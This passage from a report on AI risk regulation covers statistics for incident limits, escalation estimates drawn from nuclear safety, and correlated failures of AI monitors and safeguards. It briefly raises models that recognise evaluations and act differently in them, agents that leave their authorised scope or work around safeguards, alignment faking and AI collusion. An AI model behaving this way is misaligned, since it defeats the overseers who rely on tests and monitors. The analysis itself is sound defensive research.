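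*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that AI incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use. It compares an index of incidents with an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, tokens (the small units of text that models process) and business spending. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 percent.

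That is a large fall, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests on only three yearly points, and some series have no data for 2023. The incident index mixes completed harm with misuse that the companies stopped. Trout and colleagues suspect that news databases miss a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if AI were no safer.

Trout and colleagues checked their result by leaving out one or two data series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. This agreement gives only limited support because all the versions reuse the same few series. In the remaining version, the only incident data left were the two companies' own disclosures, and the ratio rose sharply, which they attribute partly to the missing data.

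Their only comparison within a single company is more informative. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 while ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by about an eighth. A modest change in how hard OpenAI looked for violations could produce or hide a difference of that size.

The same paper warns that the largest losses are growing. Its examples run from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company claims that false statements by Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Lawsuits over deaths followed. The concern is reasonable, but a few examples can't establish a trend, and some of these losses are only alleged so far. The largest loss also tends to increase just because there are more incidents, as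 the tallest person in a crowd of 1,000 is usually taller than the tallest in a crowd of 10.

The lead author works for an AI insurer, which also produced the usage analysis. This could bias the results in either direction, because an insurer wants customers to worry about AI but also wants the risk to look insurable. Even if the figures are accurate, they would not help a developer with a yearly limit, because the incident index roughly doubled every year.

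### What a small count can prove

Suppose a regulator has perfect records, and they show three incidents in a year. The true rate could still be much higher or lower than three. If incidents form a Poisson process, a true rate of 0.62 a year would produce three or more incidents in only 2.5 percent of years. A true rate of 8.77 would produce three or fewer in only 2.5 percent of years. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Larger counts narrow the range:

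| Incidents in a year | 95 percent interval for the true yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

If there are no incidents in T years, the calculation is simpler. With a true rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none is:

P(no incidents) = e^(−λT)

If incidents occur at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. After T years without an incident, the upper 95 percent bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T. One year without an incident shows only that the rate is probably below 3 a year. To support a limit of 0.001 incidents a year from experience alone, a developer would need about 3,000 years without an incident.

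The same formula works for tasks as well as years, and data on tasks accumulate much faster. If three million tasks pass without an incident, the upper bound is about one incident per million tasks. A per-task limit is therefore easier to check than a yearly one, as long as the monitoring would have caught any incident.

A regulator must also decide who carries the burden of proof. If the limit is 5 incidents a year and either side must make its case with 95 percent confidence, the developer can show that its true rate is below 5 only if it has no more than one incident. The regulator can show that the rate is above 5 only if there are at least ten, so a count from two to nine proves neither. For severe incidents, it seems sensible to put the burden on the developer, although some safe developers would then fail by bad luck. The regulator could instead limit the observed count, which is simpler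 to enforce but would also sometimes penalise developers for bad luck.

These intervals assume that incidents are independent. This was close to true for the autonomous-vehicle incidents, where the variance of the monthly counts was 1.2 times the mean (in a Poisson process the two are equal). For deepfakes, the variance was more than 12 times the mean, although some of the excess came from rapid growth. If clustering alone produced such a variance, the intervals would need to be roughly three and a half times as wide. AI agents that share a fault or coordinate could easily cause clusters of incidents, so a regulator should treat the Poisson intervals as the narrowest plausible ones.

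### New models and new uses

More years of data narrow the interval only if what is being measured stays the same. A new model may have different abilities and faults from the last one, and the same model becomes riskier if its developer gives it access to email or a bank account. Trout and colleagues make this point about insurance. They say the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a prediction based on past losses soon goes out of date. They suggest using performance tests to help set premiums in the meantime.

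A rolling limit would deal with part of the problem by counting only recent incidents, such as those in the past 12 months. Suppose the limit is 5 incidents, and a developer replaces a model that causes 2 a year with one that causes 12. The expected rolling count passes 5 after about three and a half months, by which time the new model has caused three or four incidents.

A shorter window shows a change sooner but gives more false alarms. With a 12-month window, the old model has less than a 2 percent chance of exceeding the limit of 5 incidents. The equivalent limit for three months is 1.25, so two incidents would exceed it. The old model has a 9 percent chance of that in any quarter.

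A per-model limit starts a new count with each release, so an old model's good record can't offset its successor's incidents. But a new model has almost no evidence in its favour. After one month without incidents, the upper bound on its rate is still 36 a year. A developer with ten models, each limited to 5 incidents a year, could have 50 a year without exceeding any limit. The regulator would also need a cap on the developer's total, and a rule for when an update or a new permission counts as a new model.

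Staged release would help with the lack of evidence. If a developer began with 100,000 closely monitored tasks a day, a month without incidents would suggest a rate below one per million tasks. This works only if the early tasks resemble the later ones, and people who want to misuse the model may not get access until public release.

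## Estimating the share of incidents that become catastrophic

Paired limits require two numbers, and even a perfect count of incidents would give a regulator only one of them. The other, the share of incidents that become catastrophic, is harder to estimate because the regulator needs it before the first catastrophe, when the observed share is still zero for careful and careless developers alike.

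### What a clean record can prove

A long run of incidents without a catastrophe is some evidence that the share is low. If a fraction p of incidents become catastrophes, and the incidents are independent, then:

P(no catastrophe in n incidents) = (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1, this probability drops below 5 percent at the 29th incident. A developer with 29 incidents and no catastrophes can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its share is below 0.1. Stricter limits take far more incidents:

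| Limit on the share | Incidents needed with no catastrophe | Incidents needed with one catastrophe | Years to build a clean record at 10 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 300 |

A strict limit on incidents makes the wait much longer, because better prevention leaves fewer incidents from which to judge a developer's mitigation. A developer with 0.001 incidents a year would need 29,000 years to collect 29 of them.

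Starting the count earlier produces more incidents but doesn't shorten the time needed to confirm the share that become catastrophic. In the earlier example of agents that cause one catastrophe a century, one definition gave 100 incidents a year and a share of 0.0001, while a later starting point gave one incident a year and a share of 0.01. Confirming the first share takes about 30,000 incidents and confirming the second takes about 300, so either takes about 300 years. In general, the time needed is about 3 divided by the catastrophe frequency.

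These figures also hold only if incidents are independent and comparable. Suppose a developer's agents caused 100 incidents and none became a catastrophe. If the incidents were independent, the upper bound on the share that become catastrophic would be about 3 percent. But if five faults caused all of them, the record would be closer to five independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 45 percent.

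The bigger problem is probably that the incidents aren't comparable. An agent that reads files on a medical statistics portal has little opportunity to do a billion dollars of damage, so a hundred such incidents provide almost no evidence about an agent inside a power company's network. Developers also keep replacing their models and safeguards, so last year's clean record applies to the old ones. Some incidents aren't over yet, since a criminal may use a password stolen this year in an attack next year.

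*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, explains that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to check it against, but people build these models to avoid those outcomes. A regulator therefore needs an indirect way to estimate the share of incidents that become catastrophic.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

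AI incidents that cost millions of dollars will probably be much more common than ones that cost billions. If losses become rarer at a steady rate as they grow, a regulator could measure that rate on the smaller ones and extend it. The usual formula is a power law:

Pr(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ

Here S is the size of the loss, C is a constant, and the exponent μ sets how quickly large losses thin out. A low exponent means a heavy tail, with relatively many enormous losses. To find the share of incidents costing at least m that also cost at least L, divide the probability of L by the probability of m. The constant cancels:

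share = (m / L)^μ

| Exponent | Share of million-dollar incidents that reach a billion dollars | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.008 | 1 in 126 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1 in 32,000 |

If only a tenth of all incidents cost a million dollars in the first place, the escalation share is a tenth of these figures.

The estimated share depends heavily on the exponent, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of incidents. Suppose a regulator has 30 incidents that cost over a million dollars and estimates an exponent of 1. The 95 percent range for the exponent is about 0.64 to 1.36, so the share that reach a billion dollars could be anywhere from 0.00008 to 0.012. A developer facing a limit of 0.001 might be well below it or at twelve times the limit.

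Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare the tail in safety analyses with the tail in accident records. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) used a database of 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 that each killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The frequencies estimated by probabilistic risk assessments fell much faster above $1 billion, and were too low by a factor of about 100 for events that large.

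The count of the worst accidents supports the same conclusion. Sornette and colleagues count three to five core damage accidents and two to four large releases, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three. At least two thirds of core damage accidents therefore led to a large release, compared with the tenth that reactor regulators often aim for. If the true share were a tenth, the chance of two or more releases in three accidents would be about 3 percent. But the sample is tiny, as Sornette and colleagues acknowledge, and Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment that surrounds most Western reactors.

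Sornette and colleagues found that incidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but the distribution of losses did not change significantly. They conclude that the industry got better at preventing incidents without getting much better at mitigating them. (They put the fall in incidents at roughly 70 percent, although their yearly rates, 3.6 before and slightly above 2 after, imply closer to 40 percent.) With so few events in each period, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement in mitigation. Still, a falling incident count does not show that the share that escalate has fallen too.

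Sornette and colleagues also explain how careful analysts could get the tail so wrong. In their simple model, an accident moves up to the next level of severity with probability β, and each level multiplies the added damage by Λ. If Λ is above 1, the exponent is:

μ = |ln β| / ln Λ

The values β = 0.9 and Λ = 1.05 fit the safety analyses and give an exponent of about 2.2. For the accident records, the best fit is β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which gives about 0.5, slightly below the exponent measured directly from those records. Each parameter differs by only 0.05 between the two fits, but with an exponent of 2.2, about one in 3 million accidents that reach a million dollars would go on to reach a billion, and with 0.5, about one in 40 would. Any estimate of an escalation share that multiplies many steps together is sensitive to small differences in the same way.

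Sornette and colleagues say their database is not reliable enough for policy recommendations, and the safety curve they used dates from the 1970s. The exponent is stable only for losses above about $30 million, so extrapolating from $1 million would be risky even for reactors.

A heavy tail is one reason to limit the share of incidents that become catastrophic instead of the average loss. If the power law's exponent is 1 or less, it has no finite average, and the average observed loss tends to keep rising as more incidents are recorded. A limit on expected harm would then be hard to apply, but the fraction of incidents with losses above a billion dollars would still be well defined.

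Extrapolating from small AI losses to large ones makes sense only if both come from the same process. That is plausible for thefts by hacking agents, which can hit one company or a thousand. It is much less plausible for weapons, because a regulator cannot use chatbot refund errors, however many there are, to estimate how often assistance with a pathogen would end in an epidemic.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a theoretical system in which extrapolation would fail completely, because losses stay at zero until some quantity, such as computing resources or the intensity of attacks, crosses a threshold. After that, losses become heavy-tailed. Perrier suggests monitoring the quantity and keeping it well below the threshold, which would require knowing which quantity matters. The model shows that a sudden change is possible but gives no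 reason to think it likely. It uses no AI data, and its proof assumes that damage becomes unlimited right at the threshold, whereas in its worked example the damage grows gradually from zero.

### Working out how close an incident came

Nuclear engineers learn more from each event by calculating how close it came to a severe accident. They call an event a precursor if it removed some of the defences against such an accident without causing one. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, start from a risk assessment of the reactor, with failure probabilities for its equipment and operators. They set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, adjust anything else the event affected, and recalculate. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

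In one example, a boiling-water reactor loses its outside electricity supply while one of its two emergency diesel generators is out of action. Ayoub and colleagues set the probability of losing outside power to 1, set every other initiating event to 0 and mark the generator as failed. The resulting conditional core damage probability is 0.0013, or about 1 in 770.

Sometimes a safeguard breaks but nothing disturbs the plant before the repair. The calculation then has to include how long the plant was exposed:

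conditional core damage probability = 1 − e^(−F × T)

F is the core damage frequency with the safeguard broken, and T is the time until the repair. In another example, one of a pressurised-water reactor's three auxiliary feedwater pumps is unavailable for a month, which raises the core damage frequency from 3.9 to 7.4 per 100,000 reactor-years. The probability of core damage over that month is about 6.1 in a million instead of 3.2, so the broken pump added about 2.9 in a million.

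An AI version could begin with an agent that has just got into an outsider's system. Say that a catastrophe then requires three more failures, with these invented probabilities, each given the failures before it:

- the developer does not stop the agent within a day (0.2)
- the victim does not contain it (0.1)
- the agent reaches a system where it can do a billion dollars of damage (0.01)

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.0002 chance that an incident becomes catastrophic. If investigators find that the developer's monitoring was switched off during the incident, they change the probability that monitoring fails from 0.2 to 1, which raises the result to 0.001. They can also estimate the risk added by an outage during which nothing happened. If the developer averages 12 incidents a year and its monitoring is down for a month, the chance of a catastrophe that month is about 0.001 instead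 of 0.0002, so the outage added about 0.0008.

With a conditional probability for each of n incidents, a regulator could estimate the escalation share by taking the average:

escalation share ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Suppose a developer has 20 incidents, none of which became catastrophic. Investigators give 18 of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of having become catastrophic, one a 1 in 1,000 chance and one a 1 in 50 chance. The average, about 0.001, is the estimated share of incidents that become catastrophic. Without these judgments, the absence of catastrophes would only show that the share was below about 0.14. However, the lower estimate depends mostly on one judgment, because the worst incident contributes 94 percent of the total. If investigators should have given that incident a 1 in 5 chance instead of 1 in 50, the estimated share rises to about 0.01.

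The reactor method is also weakest at the stage that matters most for AI. Ayoub and colleagues calculate the path from a fault to core damage in detail, with 77 fault trees for pressurised-water reactors alone. For the path from core damage to a large early release, which corresponds to the escalation share, they assume as a rule of thumb that containment fails a tenth of the time, unless the event itself bypassed or disabled it. Precursor analysis therefore gives AI regulators a good procedure, but not a detailed model of what happens after an incident begins.

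Even for reactors, the results are approximate. Ayoub and colleagues designed generic models, which they describe as suitable for order-of-magnitude estimates of precursors. They report very good agreement with published assessments. This is fair for pressurised-water reactors, but two of the three published figures they list for boiling-water reactors fall below the 5th percentile of their estimate, one by a factor of four.

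AI agents lack the long failure records that pumps have, and a capable agent might look for ways around the other safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes people can identify most failure modes in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems in open-ended environments. They also find that AI near misses are not well documented. To learn what stopped an agent, an investigator needs both the agent's logs and the victim's.

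### Asking experts about each step

If there are no suitable incidents to analyse, a regulator can write down the steps that might lead to a catastrophe and ask experts how likely each one is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Their formula for expected damage is much the same as Anterola and colleagues', but they split the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker. The chance of success is again a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack. The steps come from a standard catalogue of hacking tactics, such as getting into the network and moving between machines.

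Murray and colleagues estimated every factor without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. The benchmark score is therefore an input to the estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores should be used this way, because a capability score measures a source of risk, not the risk itself.

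The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates about one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and made all the estimates again. A computer combined the results by repeatedly picking one expert and drawing values from that person's ranges, so that each run reflected one expert's optimism or pessimism throughout.

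For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented experts. They compared its answers with the humans' on the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were on average within 6 percent of the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

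The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities, and most of all about quantities for more capable AI. A few very high values pulled the average of their combined estimate above its 75th percentile. One expert, apparently having overlooked the baseline, estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it. In two of the nine scenarios, today's AI seemed to reduce the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model, which predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline's. Those ranges left out the most expensive outcomes, which is a worrying error in a method for estimating rare disasters.

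Another weakness is treating the factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, acknowledge that most current models assume independence and that the assumption is "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has three independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.1, the attack succeeds with probability 0.001. But if half of AI models succeed at each step with probability 0.19 and the other half with probability 0.01, the average for each step is still 0.1, while the attack's average probability of success is 0.0034. Asking about an AI with a known benchmark score reduces this problem.

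To model the connections directly, experts would also have to estimate how the factors are related, probably with even less evidence. Five factors have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45.

Like Anterola and colleagues' formula, the method estimates expected damage, not the share of incidents that escalate, and Murray and colleagues admit that their experts may not have accounted properly for extreme losses. They suggest modelling the tail separately and reporting the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. A regulator would need to ask for that probability, calculated from the point where it says an incident begins. It would also need to account for the developer's safeguards, because the nine scenarios assume that attackers can use the AI without restriction, so better safeguards would not change the estimates.

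Jackson and colleagues warn that models covering only some scenarios may give a lower bound on total risk, which makes them less suitable for enforcing thresholds. Their estimates of the escalation share, however, could be too high if they leave out a common but mild kind of incident, or too low if they leave out a rare catastrophic one. The most important omission is an attack nobody has thought of, which Murray and colleagues say their approach cannot model.

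A regulator could skip the steps and ask experts directly what share of incidents will become catastrophic. The experts could allow for things a fixed scenario leaves out, such as criminals copying a profitable attack or governments intervening as the damage grows. But if two experts disagreed, the regulator wouldn't know whether they were imagining the same attack. Estimating each step shows where they disagree, and that may be its main value for now. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

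### Testing the safeguards

Staged incidents avoid the long wait for real ones. A developer can let a test agent break into a mock company every day and see whether its safeguards catch it. If m is the fraction of incidents that the safeguards miss, then:

escalation share = m × (catastrophic share of missed incidents) + (1 − m) × (catastrophic share of caught incidents)

If the safeguards stop every caught incident before it becomes a catastrophe, the escalation share can't be higher than m, the share of incidents they miss. The regulator then doesn't need to know how bad the missed incidents would be. With 299 staged intrusions and no misses, m is below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, and so is the escalation share for real intrusions of the same kind.

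An incident counts as caught only if it is stopped in time. A test that ends when the alarm goes off would count OpenAI's incident of 20 September as a success, even though the agent's work continued for hours afterward.

Real intrusions must also resemble the staged ones. Suppose safeguards miss 1 percent of ordinary intrusions and half of unusual ones, and 5 percent of real intrusions are unusual. The real miss rate is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 3.5 percent. A developer that tested only ordinary intrusions would report 1 percent, less than a third of the real rate. Human attackers widen this gap by searching for whatever the safeguards miss. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also raised the concern that models may recognise an evaluation. If a model behaves differently in tests, a high success rate there could be almost meaningless.

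Replaying a real incident makes the test more realistic but provides very few trials. In October 2026, Business Today reported that OpenAI had replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert long before the point where the agents had breached the company. A safeguard's designers usually know about the incident being replayed, so success mainly shows that they have fixed a known problem. Even if the trial were fair, one success in one trial would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 95 percent.

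### What a regulator could certify

A developer that wants approval under a share limit needs more than a plausible estimate. It needs a statement that a regulator could sign and later defend. The most that each method could support today is roughly this:

| Method | Statement a regulator could sign |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation | If large losses arise in the same way as small ones, the share is about this size, within a factor of ten or more |
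| Precursor analysis | This incident came closer to catastrophe than that one, mainly because these safeguards failed |
| Expert scenarios | These experts, considering these attacks, expect a share in this range |
| Staged tests | The safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 100 intrusions of the kinds tested |

Only the statement about staged tests gives a clear pass or fail, and it covers only the kinds of intrusion that testers thought to stage. A limit of 0.1 or 0.01 on the share of agent intrusions that become catastrophic therefore seems enforceable. A similar limit for weapons does not seem enforceable, because most of the mitigation is outside the developer's control and nobody can stage it realistically.

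Precursors and loss records are better for rejecting a claim than for approving one. Suppose a developer claims that only 1 in 100,000 of its incidents would become catastrophic. If one of its 20 incidents so far was a precursor with a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe, or if its smaller losses have a heavy tail, there is good reason to doubt the claim. A regulator could require staged tests for approval and use precursors and loss records to decide when to withdraw that approval.

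Very low limits are hard to establish even with staged tests, because showing that the share is below 0.001 takes 2,995 tests without a miss. A developer with two layers of mitigation could try testing each layer separately, which would take only 198 tests. Each layer needs 99 tests without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 3 percent of intrusions. If both pass, together they should miss fewer than 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009, of intrusions, with at least 90 percent confidence. But multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if intrusions that get past one layer are no more likely than others to get past the next.

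## When one cause both starts an incident and defeats the safeguards

Multiplying incident frequency by the share of incidents that escalate has the same weakness as multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards. If whatever makes incidents common also makes them hard to stop, a regulator who estimates the frequency and the share separately and then multiplies them will expect too few catastrophes.

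### When frequency and share rise together

Imagine that a regulator doesn't know how a new model will behave and thinks two cases are equally likely:

| | Incidents a year | Escalation share | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good case | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Bad case | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 0.0505 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the average frequency by the average share gives 0.28 catastrophes a year, but the true average is 0.50. The missing part is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. With F for incident frequency and S for escalation share:

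average of (F × S) = (average F × average S) + covariance of F and S

In both cases, the number of incidents is 4.5 away from its average and the share that become catastrophic is 0.0495 away from its average. The two are always both above or both below average, so their covariance is 4.5 × 0.0495, or about 0.22.

The original formula is still exact if the regulator averages the share over incidents instead of over cases. The bad case produces 10 of every 11 incidents, so the share of all incidents that become catastrophic is (1 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.1) / 11, or 0.091. Multiplying that by 5.5 gives 0.50 again. The simple average of 0.0505 was too low because it gave half the weight to a case that produces only 1 in 11 incidents.

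A cause that both starts incidents and defeats safeguards could let a developer pass paired limits that it should fail. Limits of 6 incidents a year and a 0.06 share becoming catastrophic seem to guarantee at most 0.36 catastrophes a year. A developer with average estimates of 5.5 and 0.0505 would meet both limits and still average 0.50 catastrophes a year. It would fail if the regulator used the share averaged over incidents. The regulator could also require the developer to meet both limits in the bad case to restore the guarantee.

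With two equally likely cases, multiplying the averages understates the expected number of catastrophes by at most a factor of two. The error can be far larger if the bad case is rare. Suppose a year has a 1 percent chance of bringing 100 incidents with a catastrophic share of 0.5, and otherwise brings 1 incident with a share of 0.001. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.012 catastrophes a year, while the true figure is again 0.50, about 42 times as high.

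Dependence can also help the regulator by making catastrophes rarer. If the year with 10 incidents had the share of 0.001 and the year with 1 incident had the share of 0.1, there would be an average of 0.055 catastrophes a year, a fifth of the figure obtained by multiplying the average number of incidents by the average share. This might happen at a developer that gets a lot of practice on small incidents. For frontier AI, dependence seems more likely to make catastrophes more common, mainly because more capable models can both cause more incidents and be harder to stop.

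*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises the use of that formula for terrorism risk, partly because it does not adjust for correlations among its three factors. Anterola and colleagues' formula for AI misuse multiplies much the same three factors, so the criticism applies to it as well.

### A rare kind of incident

Incidents also differ within a single year. If 99 percent of them escalate with probability 0.001 and the other 1 percent with probability 0.5, the overall share is:

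0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

Tests on ordinary incidents alone would again understate the share that become catastrophic, here by a factor of six. The rare kind of incident causes 83 percent of the catastrophes, but a record of 100 real incidents has a 37 percent chance of including none of that kind.

The proportion of unusual incidents may not stay at 1 percent either. If a new model raises it to 5 percent, the overall share of incidents that become catastrophic rises to 0.026, even though the safeguards are as good as before. A developer that had tested the safeguards thoroughly the previous year could honestly report that their performance had not changed.

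### Three safeguards and one shared fault

Suppose an incident becomes catastrophic only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the share of incidents that become catastrophic is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If they always fail together, the share is 0.1, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail from one shared cause, usually puts the answer somewhere between. Let c be the fraction of the time that a shared fault disables every safeguard, and q the chance that each one fails when the fault is absent. Then for n safeguards:

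P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If c is 0.01 and q is 0.091, each safeguard still fails one time in ten overall, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the shared fault.

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared fault | All fail, if always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.1 |

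A developer with three safeguards and a share limit of 0.01 would think the share of its incidents that become catastrophic was a tenth of the limit, when it exceeds the limit. Adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot bring the share below 0.01.

These figures hold only if incidents are no more likely while the fault is present. If the fault also causes incidents, the escalation share is much higher. Say there is normally one incident a year, but 20 a year while the fault is present. In a typical century, there are 99 incidents in the 99 normal years and 20 in the one faulty year, and all 20 become catastrophic. The escalation share is then about 0.17 instead of 0.0107. An inspector who checked the safeguards on random days would still find all three down only about 1 percent of the time.

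At Fukushima, the same earthquake started the emergency and defeated the safeguards. It brought down the power lines and set off the tsunami that disabled the diesel generators. Gil adds in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* that the water also reached some of the backup batteries and the systems that recorded safety data, so operators could not see what was happening inside the reactors. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* summarises the International Atomic Energy Agency's later recommendations, which included making the layers for prevention and mitigation independent and diverse enough that one hazard would not challenge them all at once.

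The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for such links systematically. Its 2007 manual, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, sets four conditions for a common-cause failure: two or more components fail or degrade, the failures are close enough together in time to put the safety function in doubt, they share a single cause and coupling mechanism, and they occur within the components' defined boundaries. The manual sorts the coupling factors into quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. Elsewhere, the NRC describes how analysts group components that are similar in such respects, because these have a high potential to fail together.

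Two AI monitors could easily belong in one of these groups. They might come from the same company, share training data, receive the same faulty update or run on the same cloud account. The NRC can estimate how often common-cause failures happen because it has collected equipment failure reports going back to 1980. An AI regulator would have to start collecting such reports.

### Capability, monitors and copies

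A more capable agent can find more ways to leave its authorised scope and do more damage before anyone stops it. When a developer replaces a model, incident frequency and escalation share may therefore rise on the same day. If the old model matched the good case above and the new one matches the bad case, the new model causes one catastrophe a year, but a regulator who multiplied the new incident count by last year's share would expect 0.01 a year.

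Capability may also make models' mistakes more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions and measured how much more their answers matched than their accuracy would predict. Among models of similar ability from different developers, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random.

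Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested safeguards. Kim and colleagues' figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together, which is what matters for a pair of monitors. Two monitors could give the same wrong answer every time they both failed and still rarely fail together.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures directly. The test set had 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a safeguard should block. Yang compared language models acting as judges with a layer of fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

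| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

So a second judge missed about half of the dangerous actions that had got past the first, while the rules missed only about an eighth of those that had got past a judge. Yang turns this into an equivalent number of independent layers:

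number of layers = ln(rate at which all miss) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges in the table count as 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge count as about 2.

In the two-layer test from the previous section, the combined miss rate could be as high as 0.015 instead of 0.0009 if the second layer missed half of what got past the first, as Yang's second judge did.

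The result for rules is probably too favourable, because their developers had tuned them on part of the test set and patched them after seeing another part. On the remaining cases, the rules missed 53 percent of dangerous actions, and pairing them with a judge gave results only midway between full dependence and independence. It is also unclear why the judges failed together. Some actions may be hard to recognise as dangerous, and this difficulty explained 32 to 62 percent of the judges' dependence, depending on the method. Using a second judge from another company would not help much with those actions.

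Using one model as both worker and monitor is even riskier. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a single model family that writes software, defends it and tests it. A flaw that the family tends to miss can enter when the software is written and survive the other two stages. The paper cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which five coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, with substantial overlap in how the versions failed. If a model both wrote and tested a developer's safeguard software, the tests may come back clean because the model missed the same flaw both times.

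Large numbers of copies don't help. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model forecast events together and were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors, is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With the measured error correlation of 0.68, averaging a thousand copies would still reduce error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. Forecasting is a different task from watching for intrusions, but the same arithmetic would apply to monitors with equally correlated errors.

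Different companies' models may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations overstate how much the models have in common, because some events surprise everybody. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

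Copies of a faulty agent can also raise both numbers by overwhelming the staff who respond. If a developer has enough staff to handle five intrusions at once and a shared flaw causes 50, most will continue unattended, even though each might have been easy to stop on its own.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is the most direct study of shared weaknesses in AI safety. It begins with ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

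To see where real techniques fall between those extremes, they took seven ways of aligning a model and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The conditions were:

- the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude with one another
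- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

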